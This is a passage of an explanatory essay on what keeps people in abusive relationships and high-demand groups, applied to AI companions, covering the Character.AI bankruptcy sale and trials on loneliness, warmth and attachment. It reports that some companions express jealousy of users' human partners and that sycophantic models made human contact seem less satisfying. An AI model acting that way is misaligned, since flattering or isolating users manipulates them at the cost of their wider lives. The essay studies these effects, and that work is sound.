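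This is close to the test that the commune studies lack, because the customers had already chosen to subscribe and a card's expiry date has nothing to do with how much they like the service. Some who dropped out may have meant to continue but not got round to it, so the estimates could be somewhat high.

Forgetting to cancel is a weak kind of self-reinforcing influence, if it counts at all. Someone who pays for an app for a year without opening it has lost money but has had no contact with the product. The number of paying subscribers to an AI companion is therefore a poor guide to how many people are attached to it. A company can also profit from an awkward cancellation page even when the user isn't attached to its product.

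### What the user of an AI companion gives up

The company normally stores a companion's memory, personality and conversation history on its own servers. The user has helped make all of these by choosing a character, correcting it and telling it things over months. Most of that effort is of no use anywhere else, which makes it an investment in Rusbult's sense.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied this in Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. From 895,600 posts in 260 communities, they used an AI model to select those probably written by someone aged 13 to 17. Further filtering left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. In 584 of these posts, about 15%, users described how updates, subscriptions, filters, data practices or technical faults affected their relationship with a companion. The model was set up to find accounts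 of dependence and distress, so that share can't be taken as a figure for teenagers in general. The researchers reworded the published quotations to protect the people who wrote them.

One user kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. Another was thinking of spending money they didn't really have, to see how a new companion would develop without restrictions. Several had started trying to preserve their history with their characters. One copied old conversations into a second account to continue with the same characters, and another kept reminding a character of things it had forgotten. When one user lost access, they used an AI coding tool to build a replacement for the whole platform because they found waiting intolerable.

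Copying the record did not always preserve the relationship. One user thought they could recreate the character on another service, but that it wouldn't feel like the same companion. The new service would have the same text but a different model, with different phrasing and ways of responding. Data portability, the usual remedy, may therefore recover only part of what a user loses by switching.

A user who moves to a competitor leaves the shared history behind, but one who just stops opening the app usually loses nothing for good, because the account remains unless the user or the company deletes it. That makes it easy to stop, but also very easy to go back. To go back, Claire had to sit through meetings in which nobody would speak to her, whereas a companion user who gives in at two in the morning can pick up the conversation where it broke off.

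The stored history may not hold people as strongly as these accounts suggest. A large trial that varied companions' memory found mostly null effects, and in *Living with AI Companions*, people who confided more in a chatbot were not significantly more likely to keep using it. The Reddit posts come from people who felt strongly enough to post. Perhaps the history matters a great deal to a few attached users and hardly at all to everyone else, in which case an average across all users would mostly miss the effect.

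### The sale of Character.AI

Users of Character.AI, a platform for creating and chatting with characters, have recently had to find out who owns these histories. The platform's parent company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. According to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company sought to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims. Disney offered $20 million, but only for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims, so the app itself had no buyer.

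In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set out nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its users' data. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the standard contract the company filed on 5 November contained none of them. The company then chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed one day earlier. It tried to keep the backer's identity secret until the judge insisted on disclosure, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The $10 million opening bid depended on a court order that would transfer users' chats without asking for their consent again, according to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026).

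By late November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia were opposing the sale of Character.AI's user data. They said the data included chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, and that the company had promised users never to sell it (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

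Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (Character.AI Team, 2026) valued the bid at over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) put the cash at $24.7 million. The buyer gets the brand, the apps and the AI models. Character.AI denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the information was moving with the platform so that people could keep using their accounts, characters and chat histories without interruption, and that no accounts of under-18 users would be transferred.

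The company has a point about continuity, since adult users would lose their companions if the histories didn't move, and some people grieve when that happens. But it also means that users can't keep a companion without letting the new owner have their conversations. The excluded teenagers have no choice either, because their accounts won't go to the buyer. Kibbutz members forfeited their share of the property if they left, but while they lived there they could vote on what happened to it. Character.AI's users had no such vote and had to rely on state officials to object for them.

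As of 5 December 2026, the court had not yet approved the sale. It had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the transfer around the end of the month.

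## Weakening the alternatives outside

A person can also find it hard to leave because life outside has got worse. An abusive man can cause this by cutting his partner off from the people and income she would need to live without him.

### Isolation and control of money

Monitoring makes isolation easier. If a man reads his partner's messages and questions her about every outing, then having coffee with a friend leads to an argument. She may start declining invitations even if he never forbids her to go, and after enough refusals, her friends stop asking. When she later needs a spare room or someone to mind the children, she may have nobody left to ask.

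Control of work and money has a similar effect. A man might take his partner's wages, or keep making her late until she loses her job. UK law defines economic abuse as behaviour that substantially harms someone's ability to acquire, use or keep money or property, or to obtain goods and services. The Institute for Women's Policy Research, in the US, surveyed survivors of abuse and concluded that its economic effects made leaving harder. Of the respondents, 89% were parents and 55% had a child aged four or under, so many would have needed childcare before they could support themselves. The sample was not representative, and survivors can't know what they would have earned with a different partner.

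### What happened to women's earnings in Finland

Adams-Prassl, Huttunen and colleagues (2023), in *The Dynamics of Abusive Relationships*, estimated this from Finnish administrative records. They linked every police report filed between 2006 and 2019 to annual data on employment, earnings and who lived with whom. The police data identify both victim and suspect, so the researchers could find the 13,767 women whose male partners were later reported for assaulting, threatening or otherwise abusing them.

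The study follows the women from before they moved in with the man, rather than from the first police report. About half of the couples had no report until at least two years after moving in, and much of the economic damage might already have happened by then.

In the five years before the move, the women's employment rate rose by 21% and their earnings by 34%. In the two years after it, employment fell by 4% and earnings by 6%. But these women were already worse off than others. Only 51% had a job in the year before the move, compared with 66% of women who moved in with men who had no such record. The researchers therefore matched each victim with five women who moved in with a partner at the same time and whose relationships never led to a report. The matched women had the same employment status in the year before and a similar age, education and earnings history. Their partners also resembled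 the victim's partner in age, education, work and past violence. The estimate is

effect = change in victims' outcomes − change in matched women's outcomes

with both changes measured from the year before the move.

Over the next five years, victims were 6.4 percentage points less likely than their matches to have a job, a fall of 12% from their earlier employment rate. They also earned about €1,750 a year less. The paper reports this as 26% of their average earnings in the three years before the move, but it is only about 14% of the €12,137 they averaged in the last of those years. The 26% probably comes from comparing each woman with her own past earnings, which gives more weight to large proportional falls among low earners. The losses began as soon as the couples moved in together, and the men did not make up for them by earning more.

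The researchers checked several other explanations. Losing a job and needing somewhere to live does not seem to be what led women to move in with abusive men, since victims' employers had not shrunk or cut pay more than those of the matched women. Having children doesn't explain the result either, as the effect on employment was almost identical among women who had no new child. Nor do the victims seem to be women who cut back on work whenever they move in with someone. About half had also lived with another man without any report of violence, and their earnings relative to matched women did 20% worse in the first two years with the abusive partner than with the other man. Women whose partners had been violent only towards other people lost almost nothing.

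The abusive men's other partners also lost work, though somewhat less, even when they never reported violence. This suggests that the men behaved similarly across relationships.

The records show that the women lost work, but not how. One man may have forbidden his partner to take a job, while another's partner may have been too frightened or exhausted to keep hers. Both women would end up with worse alternatives, but only the first man was controlling his partner's work. Victims in Finland report only about 10% of physical assaults to the police, so some of the matched women were probably victims too, which would make the estimated losses too small.

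### Why an abuser would reduce his partner's income

A man who stops his partner from working loses his share of her wages. Adams-Prassl and colleagues built a model to explain why he might do it anyway, and why women with mid-level education and earnings lost the most work.

In the model, a couple live together for two periods, and the woman doesn't know at first whether her partner is abusive. An abusive man can be violent, use coercive control, or do neither. If he is violent, she knows at once that he is abusive. Coercive control is harder to recognise because she notices only that going to work has become more of a strain, which can also happen in an ordinary household. If she doesn't work in the first period, she can't find work in the second.

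She receives a share λ of the household's income, so she works if

λw > e

where w is her wage and e is what the effort of working costs her. Coercive control raises e. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gets half the household's income, her wage is 20 and e is 6. She works, because 10 is more than 6. If he makes her working life difficult enough to raise e to 12, she stops.

Suppose also that the household has 28 without her wage, counting his income and the savings from sharing a home, and that working would take her only 4 in effort if she lived alone. If e returns to 6 in the second period, her options then are as follows.

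| | She kept her job | She gave it up |
|---|---|---|
| Value of staying, without violence | 18 | 14 |
| Value of living alone | 16 | 0 |
| Harm from violence that would make her leave | More than 2 | More than 14 |

Losing her job lowers the value of the relationship to her, but it lowers the value of living alone much more. In the rule S + C > A, satisfaction (S) falls by 4 and alternatives (A) by 16. He gives up 10 in each period, but she will now put up with much more violence before she leaves.

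A man has less reason to pressure a woman to stop working if her wage is very low, because she has little to leave for anyway. If her wage is high, it would take a great deal of pressure to make her stop, he would lose more money, and he would be more likely to show her what he is like. His incentive can therefore be strongest when her wage is in between.

The researchers built the model to explain results they already had, and they prove only that it can produce this pattern. But they also tested its assumption that better alternatives lead women to leave. They estimated demand for women's work in each area from its mix of industries and how those industries were doing elsewhere in Finland. When demand rose, abusive couples became 5 percentage points more likely to break up, while other couples became less likely to. This is better evidence of cause than the questionnaire studies of the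 investment model, because the women's alternatives improved for reasons outside the relationship.

### How groups replace outside friends

A high-demand group can weaken a member's outside ties while giving them plenty of company. In 1965 the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described how people had joined a small group of Sun Myung Moon's early American followers in California. They concluded that a convert needed close ties to members and outside ties that were weak, absent or neutralised. Some recruits therefore had poor alternatives before the group influenced them.

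Membership can then use up the time that outside friendships need, as Lalich's long hours for her party did. The new friends inside the group may be just as good as the old ones, but a member who leaves risks losing them. Suppose a member loses touch with an outside friend worth 1 to her and makes an equally good friend inside the group. She has as many friends as before, but A has fallen by 1 and the value of staying has risen by 1, so her margin for staying has grown by 2.

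Many people swap friends like this when they move to another city or have children, without being trapped. Swapping friends keeps someone from leaving only if the new friends would drop them for it, as Claire's friends among the Jehovah's Witnesses did. The evidence that groups cause members to lose outside friends is also much weaker than the Finnish evidence on earnings, because it comes largely from former members' memories, and no national register records who a person's friends were before they joined.

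### The prediction for AI companions

An AI companion can fill evenings that the user would otherwise have spent with people, and it can make those people seem busy or critical by comparison, though it can't take the user's wages or lock the front door. Some companions also express jealousy of human partners. These effects suggest that heavy users will see less of other people over time. Users with few friends would probably suffer most, because losing one of two friends leaves a person much worse off than losing one of twenty.

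SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes a similar argument by Zhang Qiyang and colleagues in Singapore. They expect companions to deepen social inequality because well-connected users will practise on them, while isolated users will use them as a substitute for people. But practice might help isolated users too. A shy person who rehearses a difficult conversation with a chatbot may then go and have it, which would improve their alternatives to the chatbot.

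### Whether lonely people choose companions

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, 237 of whom also donated their chat histories. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026. Only 11.8% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe the relationship.

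Users with smaller social networks were more likely to use the chatbot mainly for companionship and more willing to confide in it. Those who came for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used the chatbot intensively or confided in it a lot. In general, though, more intensive use was associated with higher well-being.

The study doesn't support the prediction about people with few friends. Users with smaller networks had lower well-being, as in earlier research, but Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that using a chatbot for companionship changed that relationship. They also surveyed everyone only once, so the data can't show whether chatbots make people unhappy or unhappy people turn to chatbots. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) therefore overstates the evidence, even with "may"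 in it.

Surveying the same people repeatedly at least shows which change came first. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn did this over a year with more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries, as PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes. When they measured loneliness with a single question, people who increased their social use of chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using them more did not lead to feeling less connected. The evidence that lonely people choose chatbots therefore comes from a better measure than the evidence that chatbots make people lonelier. Folk and Dunn called their analyses exploratory and urged caution about both findings.

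*Living with AI Companions* linked sustained use to less human contact, but the researchers measured that contact only at the follow-up, at the same time as chatbot use. Increased chatbot use may have led people to stop seeing friends, or they may have turned to chatbots more after their friends moved away. Of the 1,182 users in the first survey, 63% did not return for the second. The most intensive users and those who were happier at the start were less likely to return, and a statistical correction can only partly make up for their absence.

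Another approach is to match users with similar people who don't use companions, as the Finnish researchers did with couples. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes research that compared social media posts and also drew on what users themselves reported. It found that the effects depended heavily on context. Matching works less well for companion users than for the Finnish couples, because the Finnish researchers had years of earnings records from before each couple moved in together, while posts may not mention the breakup or bereavement that led someone to download a companion.

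### Trials that assign people to a chatbot

Random assignment removes this problem because, on average, the groups are equally lonely at the start. But it does so only for the factors the researchers assign. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a four-week trial at MIT and OpenAI, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

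People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they saw less of other people. This is the predicted pattern, but participants chose how long to use the chatbot, so it is no better as evidence of cause than a survey. The conditions the researchers assigned had smaller and more mixed effects. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but they tended to reduce emotional dependence. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so we can't tell from the results whether they would have been better off without one.

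*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companions help. In one experiment, a session with a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, people who talked to a companion daily for a week felt less lonely after each session than before it, and less lonely than a control group on most days. They had also underestimated how much the sessions would help.

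The control group also became less lonely over the week, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, and the analysis excluded anyone who missed a day. Even so, the relief after a session seems real. It is mainly evidence that companions raise satisfaction, since a person can feel better after a session and still have nobody to spend time with.

Longer trials have found less benefit. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes a two-week experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with nearly 300 first-term university students. Some texted a randomly chosen fellow student, some chatted daily with a highly supportive AI companion, and some wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student were less lonely at the end. Li compared loneliness before and after the two weeks, whereas De Freitas and colleagues asked people right after they had used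 the companion, so both results could be correct. The companion left students no lonelier than the journal did. But a student who spends those weeks with a chatbot instead of a classmate misses a chance to make a friend in the term when many friendships begin.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika or to play word games for three weeks. On average, Replika had no significant effect on their social health or relationships. People who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported a larger effect on their relationships with friends and family. Both findings are correlations, because the researchers did not assign how much connection people wanted or how human they found the chatbot.

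These trials tested whether companions changed how lonely people felt or how much time they spent with others. A user's opinion of other people can also get worse, even if the user sees them as often as before. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that agree with and affirm the user. First, 592 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral model. Those who used the sycophantic model expected it to take slightly more effort to get a friend, partner or relative to understand the same problem.

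In a larger experiment, 1,364 American adults either had 12 conversations with an AI over three weeks or had none. At the end, people who had talked to a sycophantic model rated their satisfaction with their social life at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had talked to a neutral one. The neutral group felt more understood by people than by the AI by 0.56 points, compared with 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. The sycophantic group spent just as much time with other people, but this still counts as a small fall in A, because A in the rule is the alternative as the person sees it. The effect was no stronger among people with weaker social ties, which again goes against the prediction that isolated users suffer most, though three weeks may be too short for such a difference to appear.

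### A trial that took AI away

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They studied existing users because giving a chatbot to people who didn't ask for one can't show what it has done to people who have used it for years. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

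The people who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the control group (by 0.10 standard deviations) and had slightly more in-person contact (by 0.18). The difference in daily social contact grew over the two weeks. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked the AI for, such as a recipe. Two weeks after the trial ended, those who had stopped were still less lonely than the control group.

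Very few of these people used ChatGPT as a companion. Of the group, 84% used it most often for productivity, and only about 3% of their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. An assistant can apparently displace human contact just by answering questions that people used to ask each other. People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from stopping, but heavy daily users did not benefit more than light ones, which doesn't fit the simple prediction that heavier use does more harm.

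The participants knew which group they were in, and the two-week group could earn $80 for staying away from AI, compared with $5.71 for the control group. Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact. More of the control group also dropped out, 26% compared with 14%. These are reasons to repeat the trial, but it is still the most direct evidence so far that AI use can reduce contact with people.

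For influence to reinforce itself, less contact with people must also make a user more likely to return to the AI. When the block ended, the two-week group reported using AI less than the control group. ChatGPT records from the participants who shared them showed a difference in the same direction, but it was not significant. Even a clear difference might only have meant that the two-week group had lost the habit of using AI. Researchers could test this better by recruiting companion users who have few friends and taking the companion away from a random half of them. They would then help a random half of each group see more people, and record who was using a companion six months later.

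## Attachment that grows while enjoyment falls

People also go back because being apart hurts. That pain doesn't have to depend on how pleasant the contact was, so it can grow while the contact gets worse. When that happens, satisfaction (S) in the rule S + C > A falls while the exit cost (C) rises, because C includes the misery of the first weeks apart. This can happen even to someone who has kept her savings, job and all her friends.

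### Traumatic bonding

Some women who leave a violent partner still long for him. In 1981 the psychologists Donald Dutton and Susan Painter proposed an explanation they called traumatic bonding. They argued that a victim becomes strongly attached to an abuser when he has far more power than she does and alternates between abuse and kindness.

The difference in power matters because a woman who never gets her way may come to doubt that she could cope alone. The alternation between violence and apology works partly through relief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary day is worth 0 to her, a violent day −5, and the next day, when her partner apologizes, 3. The two days together leave her 2 worse off, but her life improves by 8 overnight, and her partner is the one who improved it. If the violence worsens to −9 and the apologies stay the same, the two days leave her 6 worse off,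 but the improvement grows to 12. If her attachment depends more on the relief than on the total, it will strengthen as the relationship deteriorates.

Unpredictable kindness from a partner may also keep a woman hoping. Laboratory animals that got food for only some of their lever presses keep pressing much longer after the food stops than animals that got food every time. A woman whose partner is loving now and then has similar reason to wait out a long bad spell.

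The social psychologist Alexandra Stein, a former member of a political group in the US, made a related argument about high-demand groups in *Terror, Love and Brainwashing* (2017). A frightened child runs to a parent. If the parent is the one frightening the child, the child has nowhere safe to run and may cling to the parent anyway. Stein argues that a group puts its members in this position by frightening them while cutting them off from anyone else who could comfort them. On this account, isolation both lowers a member's alternatives (A) and makes the group her only source of comfort for fears the group caused.

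Dutton and Painter (1993) tested their theory in *Emotional Attachments in Abusive Relationships* by interviewing 75 women who had recently left abusive relationships, 50 of which had involved physical violence. Questionnaires covered the physical and emotional abuse, how intermittent it had been, the balance of power, and the women's finances and personal histories. Six months later, the women's attachment to their former partners had fallen by only about 27%. The total amount of abuse, its intermittency and the difference in power together accounted for 55% of the variation in attachment at that point. Intermittency and changes in the balance of power were among the strongest predictors.

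That is a close fit for three factors, but the women themselves reported both the factors and the outcome. A woman who still misses her partner may remember more of the good days, which would make his treatment of her look more intermittent. People who are anxious in all their close relationships may also find it hard to let go of anyone, abusive or not. Because the study included nobody who had left an ordinary relationship, it can't show that a 27% fall in six months is unusually slow.

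Later writers have been cautious. *Traumatic Bonding*, an encyclopedia entry, concludes that nobody has studied victims' longing after separation rigorously enough for definitive findings. *Contemporary Review of Empirical and Clinical Studies of Trauma Bonding* notes that observers have reported such attachments in hostage-taking, trafficking, child abuse and cults as well as violent relationships, but that no explanation is widely accepted. The attachment is therefore better established than the claim that intermittent abuse produces it.

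The theory predicts that users will bond most strongly with AI companions that are warm on some days and cold on others, when the user can't control which. Companies sometimes change a companion's behaviour overnight. De Freitas (2026) suggests in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that such updates could make users anxious about the relationship and more eager for reassurance. Testing the theory's prediction would require a companion whose warmth varied unpredictably. The main experiment on attachment to AI instead kept the warmth of each participant's model constant, so it tested whether attachment can outgrow enjoyment without any cruelty.

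### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting is the drive to seek it again. The two normally go together, but the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson found that they depend on partly different brain systems. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine, a chemical messenger, stopped seeking food and would have starved without help. But the rats still licked their lips as if they enjoyed it when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths.

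Addiction may make a drug user crave the drug more but enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues point out that serious harm to health or livelihood is rare. More commonly, people spend time on something they no longer much enjoy, such as scrolling on a phone, instead of sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

### A month with a warm or cold AI

Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in people's responses to relationship-seeking AI, which displays personality and feeling and tries to build a bond with the user. Their models joked, claimed to have had life experiences, confided in participants and showed an interest in them. In two trials, a total of 3,534 UK adults talked to versions of one openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B.

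To make the model warmer or colder, they used a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works out what to write next. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, one warm and one formal, and used them to find a further list of numbers, v, that would make warm replies more likely when added to the model's own numbers, h, partway through its processing:

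new h = h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how much of the vector the researchers add to the model. At 1 they add the full vector, at 0 the model behaves as normal, and at −1 they subtract the vector, which makes the model colder. They used λ values of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1.

The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector rather than an instruction to be friendly, which a participant might have undone by asking the model to behave differently. When they simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by around four points on a ten-point scale of warmth, while strongly steered ones shifted by less than 0.25. But warmer settings also made the model more sycophantic, so participants may have been responding to flattery as well as warmth.

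The larger trial lasted four weeks and had 2,028 participants. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five settings, a subject (their own emotional life or UK policy), and a model that did or did not remember earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions a month later.

After each conversation, participants in the larger trial rated how engaging the AI was from 0 to 100. In the first session, the warm models (those with λ above 0) scored 11 points higher than the cold ones (λ below 0). By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Slightly more than half of that change came from the cold models' ratings, which rose by 0.19 points a session. The warm models' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, or only about 3 points over the month. Ratings of how helpful the AI was did not differ between warm and cold models, and this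 did not change over the month.

Every Friday, participants also rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over, which the researchers called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It rose by 1.9 points a week across all the models and somewhat faster with the warmer ones, although the difference was only just statistically significant. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access, so it looks more like dread of an ending than a steadily growing craving.

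Good friends can also grow more attached while enjoying their friendship less, so these two trends need not be a bad sign. But participants also felt less understood by the AI as the weeks went by, whereas good friends usually come to understand each other better. Participants' sense of being understood fell more steeply with the warmer models.

The researchers also looked for evidence of attachment in what participants did. At the end, they said they were about to shut down the servers and offered participants a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, but 44% did it. Their separation distress averaged 66, compared with 36 among those who left immediately. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session, though this comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not randomly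 assign people to the two trials. Within the month-long trial, warm models as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than cold ones, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest model, some perhaps just out of politeness.

People who spent the month with a warm model said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 points out of 100. In the single-session trial, warm models made no significant difference to this a month later. Assignment within each trial was random, so this is good evidence that repeated contact with a warm AI increases people's stated interest in more of it.

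### Who came to want it more and like it less

The same averages could arise if some participants grew bored while others grew attached. The researchers therefore estimated trends in wanting and liking for each participant. They measured wanting by separation distress and liking by ratings of how likeable and engaging the AI was.

| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
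| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Most often, people came to like the AI more and want it more, which is how people usually respond to something they enjoy. The 23% who wanted it more but liked it less came from every version of the trial, and even included people who had debated policy with a cold model.

Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people who talked to a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person would come to want the AI more while liking it less. When they compared people who had discussed their emotions with a warm model to people who had debated policy with a cold one, they found one additional case for every 11 people. Together with the paper's odds ratios, these figures imply that the pattern appeared in about 25% of people who talked to a warm model and 21% of those who talked to a cold one. For the second comparison, they imply about 27% of the emotional,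 warm-model group and 18% of the policy, cold-model group.

Most of the 23% would therefore probably have shown the same pattern with a cold model. The classification also depends only on whether each trend went up or down, so someone whose sadness rose by a point while their liking fell by a point counts the same as someone who became distraught. The result is better evidence that warmth shifts people toward this pattern than that nearly a quarter of users are becoming dependent.

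Separation distress is also an imperfect measure of wanting. A student can be sad on the last day of a summer job that had begun to bore her, yet not want to go back. In this trial, 93% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed taking part, and they were also losing work that paid £12 an hour. These factors could explain some of the sadness in every condition, but they can't easily explain why people with warm models were sadder.

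### The effect of a moderate dose

Engagement, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked around λ = 0.5 rather than at the warmest setting, λ = 1. So did the tendency to see the AI as more like a friend than a tool. The warmest model seems to have put some people off, perhaps because they found its displays of emotion or claims about its life unconvincing. This differs from most addictions, in which larger doses generally produce more dependence.

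Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at λ = 0.28, which is closer to the setting with the largest effects than to the coldest or warmest setting. Developers who train models on people's ratings of single conversations would see that a warm model appeals to people at first but miss that this appeal later declines.

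Memory made little difference to attachment, possibly because warm models seemed more personalised even without it. Among participants whose model had no memory, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher on whether it was personalised to them.

A month with a warm model had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, general well-being, loneliness or social connection. People were in a slightly better mood after each conversation, but this effect shrank over the month. Those who discussed their emotions ended the trial with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people in the single-session trial, the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed about the same, so the emotional conversations may have taken up time without doing direct harm.

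The trial gives no sign that participants' lives outside it had got worse, so if they had gone back to the AI, it would probably have been because of how they felt about it. But they couldn't choose to go back, because the researchers set the schedule and paid for the conversations, and access ended with the trial. The model was also far smaller than the leading ones, and people may bond more readily with those. A follow-up could stop the payments, leave the AI available for free and count how many people keep using it.

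### Whether companion use is attachment or addiction

Kirk and colleagues did not find that participants were addicted, and researchers disagree about whether users of AI companions are even attached in the psychological sense. In attachment theory, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them for comfort when upset (a "safe haven"), is distressed by separation, and draws enough security from them to go out and do other things (a "secure base").

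De Freitas argues, partly from his own research, that companion users show all four. In one study he describes, Replika users rated their companion as closer than every human relationship except a family member, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT below all their human relationships. Replika users also expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology, and only a pet ranked higher. The evidence for a secure base, which De Freitas acknowledges is weaker, includes teenagers' use of companions to practise social interactions and a six-week trial in which students with a wellness companion felt more connected to their university. He adds that companions that appear to need looking after can also keep people coming back out of a sense of duty.

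Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes how they examined what 12 studies of robots and chatbots had measured. People clearly formed bonds that mattered to them, but the studies did not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. One study surveyed students who used Replika and found that 90% felt moderate to high social support from it, which is evidence of comfort but not enough to establish attachment or addiction.

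The review is selective. The records of its original search were lost, so it covers only the studies still in hand, which were rechecked, and it describes the set as incomplete. Two of the 12 studies had not been peer reviewed, and many users could be attached even if these studies don't prove it. The two sides disagree less about the facts than about how much evidence they require, and both accept that some users seek comfort from companions. Kirk and colleagues' trial adds good evidence that warmth increases distress at separation. It also found a small increase in how much people relied on the AI, but evidence for a secure base is still missing.

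Addiction is distinct from attachment and involves losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out other things, or continuing despite real harm. A widower who talks to an AI companion every evening and would miss it badly isn't addicted if he still sees his friends and can skip a night. A student who stays up until four talking to one invented character after another, misses exams and keeps failing to quit may be addicted without being attached to any of them.

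Researchers often blur attachment and addiction. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating*, a review of research on problematic AI use, cites a definition of generative AI addiction as a state in which people become excessively attached to AI and struggle to stop using it. Under that definition, a study of attachment can easily turn into a study of addiction. Many questionnaires adapt questions about social media or smartphone addiction, and *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that some may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. For example, a programmer who feels anxious when her coding assistant goes down could score highly without being emotionally attached to it.

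The strongest support for the word "addiction" comes from people who use it about themselves. Shen, Huang and colleagues' *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) exam ​ines Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to chatbots or feared they might be. According to UBC Engineering's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot*, the team compared 334 posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including conflict and relapse. Some users couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious or upset when they tried to quit, or found that their work or studies suffered. Only one of the team's three patterns centred on an emotional bond. The others were role-play in fantasy worlds and endless questions and answers.

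These accounts are hard to dismiss as ordinary enthusiasm, but the researchers chose posts by people who already worried about addiction, so the accounts can't show how common it is or whether a clinician would agree. "ChatGPT addiction" is not a recognised diagnosis, and Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, question whether it is a valid concept. The wider evidence is also thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, graded 22 empirical studies of reliance on conversational AI, placing 16 in the lower category and rating six as moderate.

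Some people probably use chatbots compulsively, but most users, including most who are fond of a companion, probably don't. Influence can reinforce itself even in people who are far from addicted. The widower might decide he would rather spend his evenings elsewhere, then go back after three nights because he couldn't bear the quiet. No clinician would diagnose him with anything, but his distress would still have brought him back.

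### How many users are affected

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company looked for people who seemed attached at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations, which is a much stricter standard than feeling sad at the end of a week's conversations.

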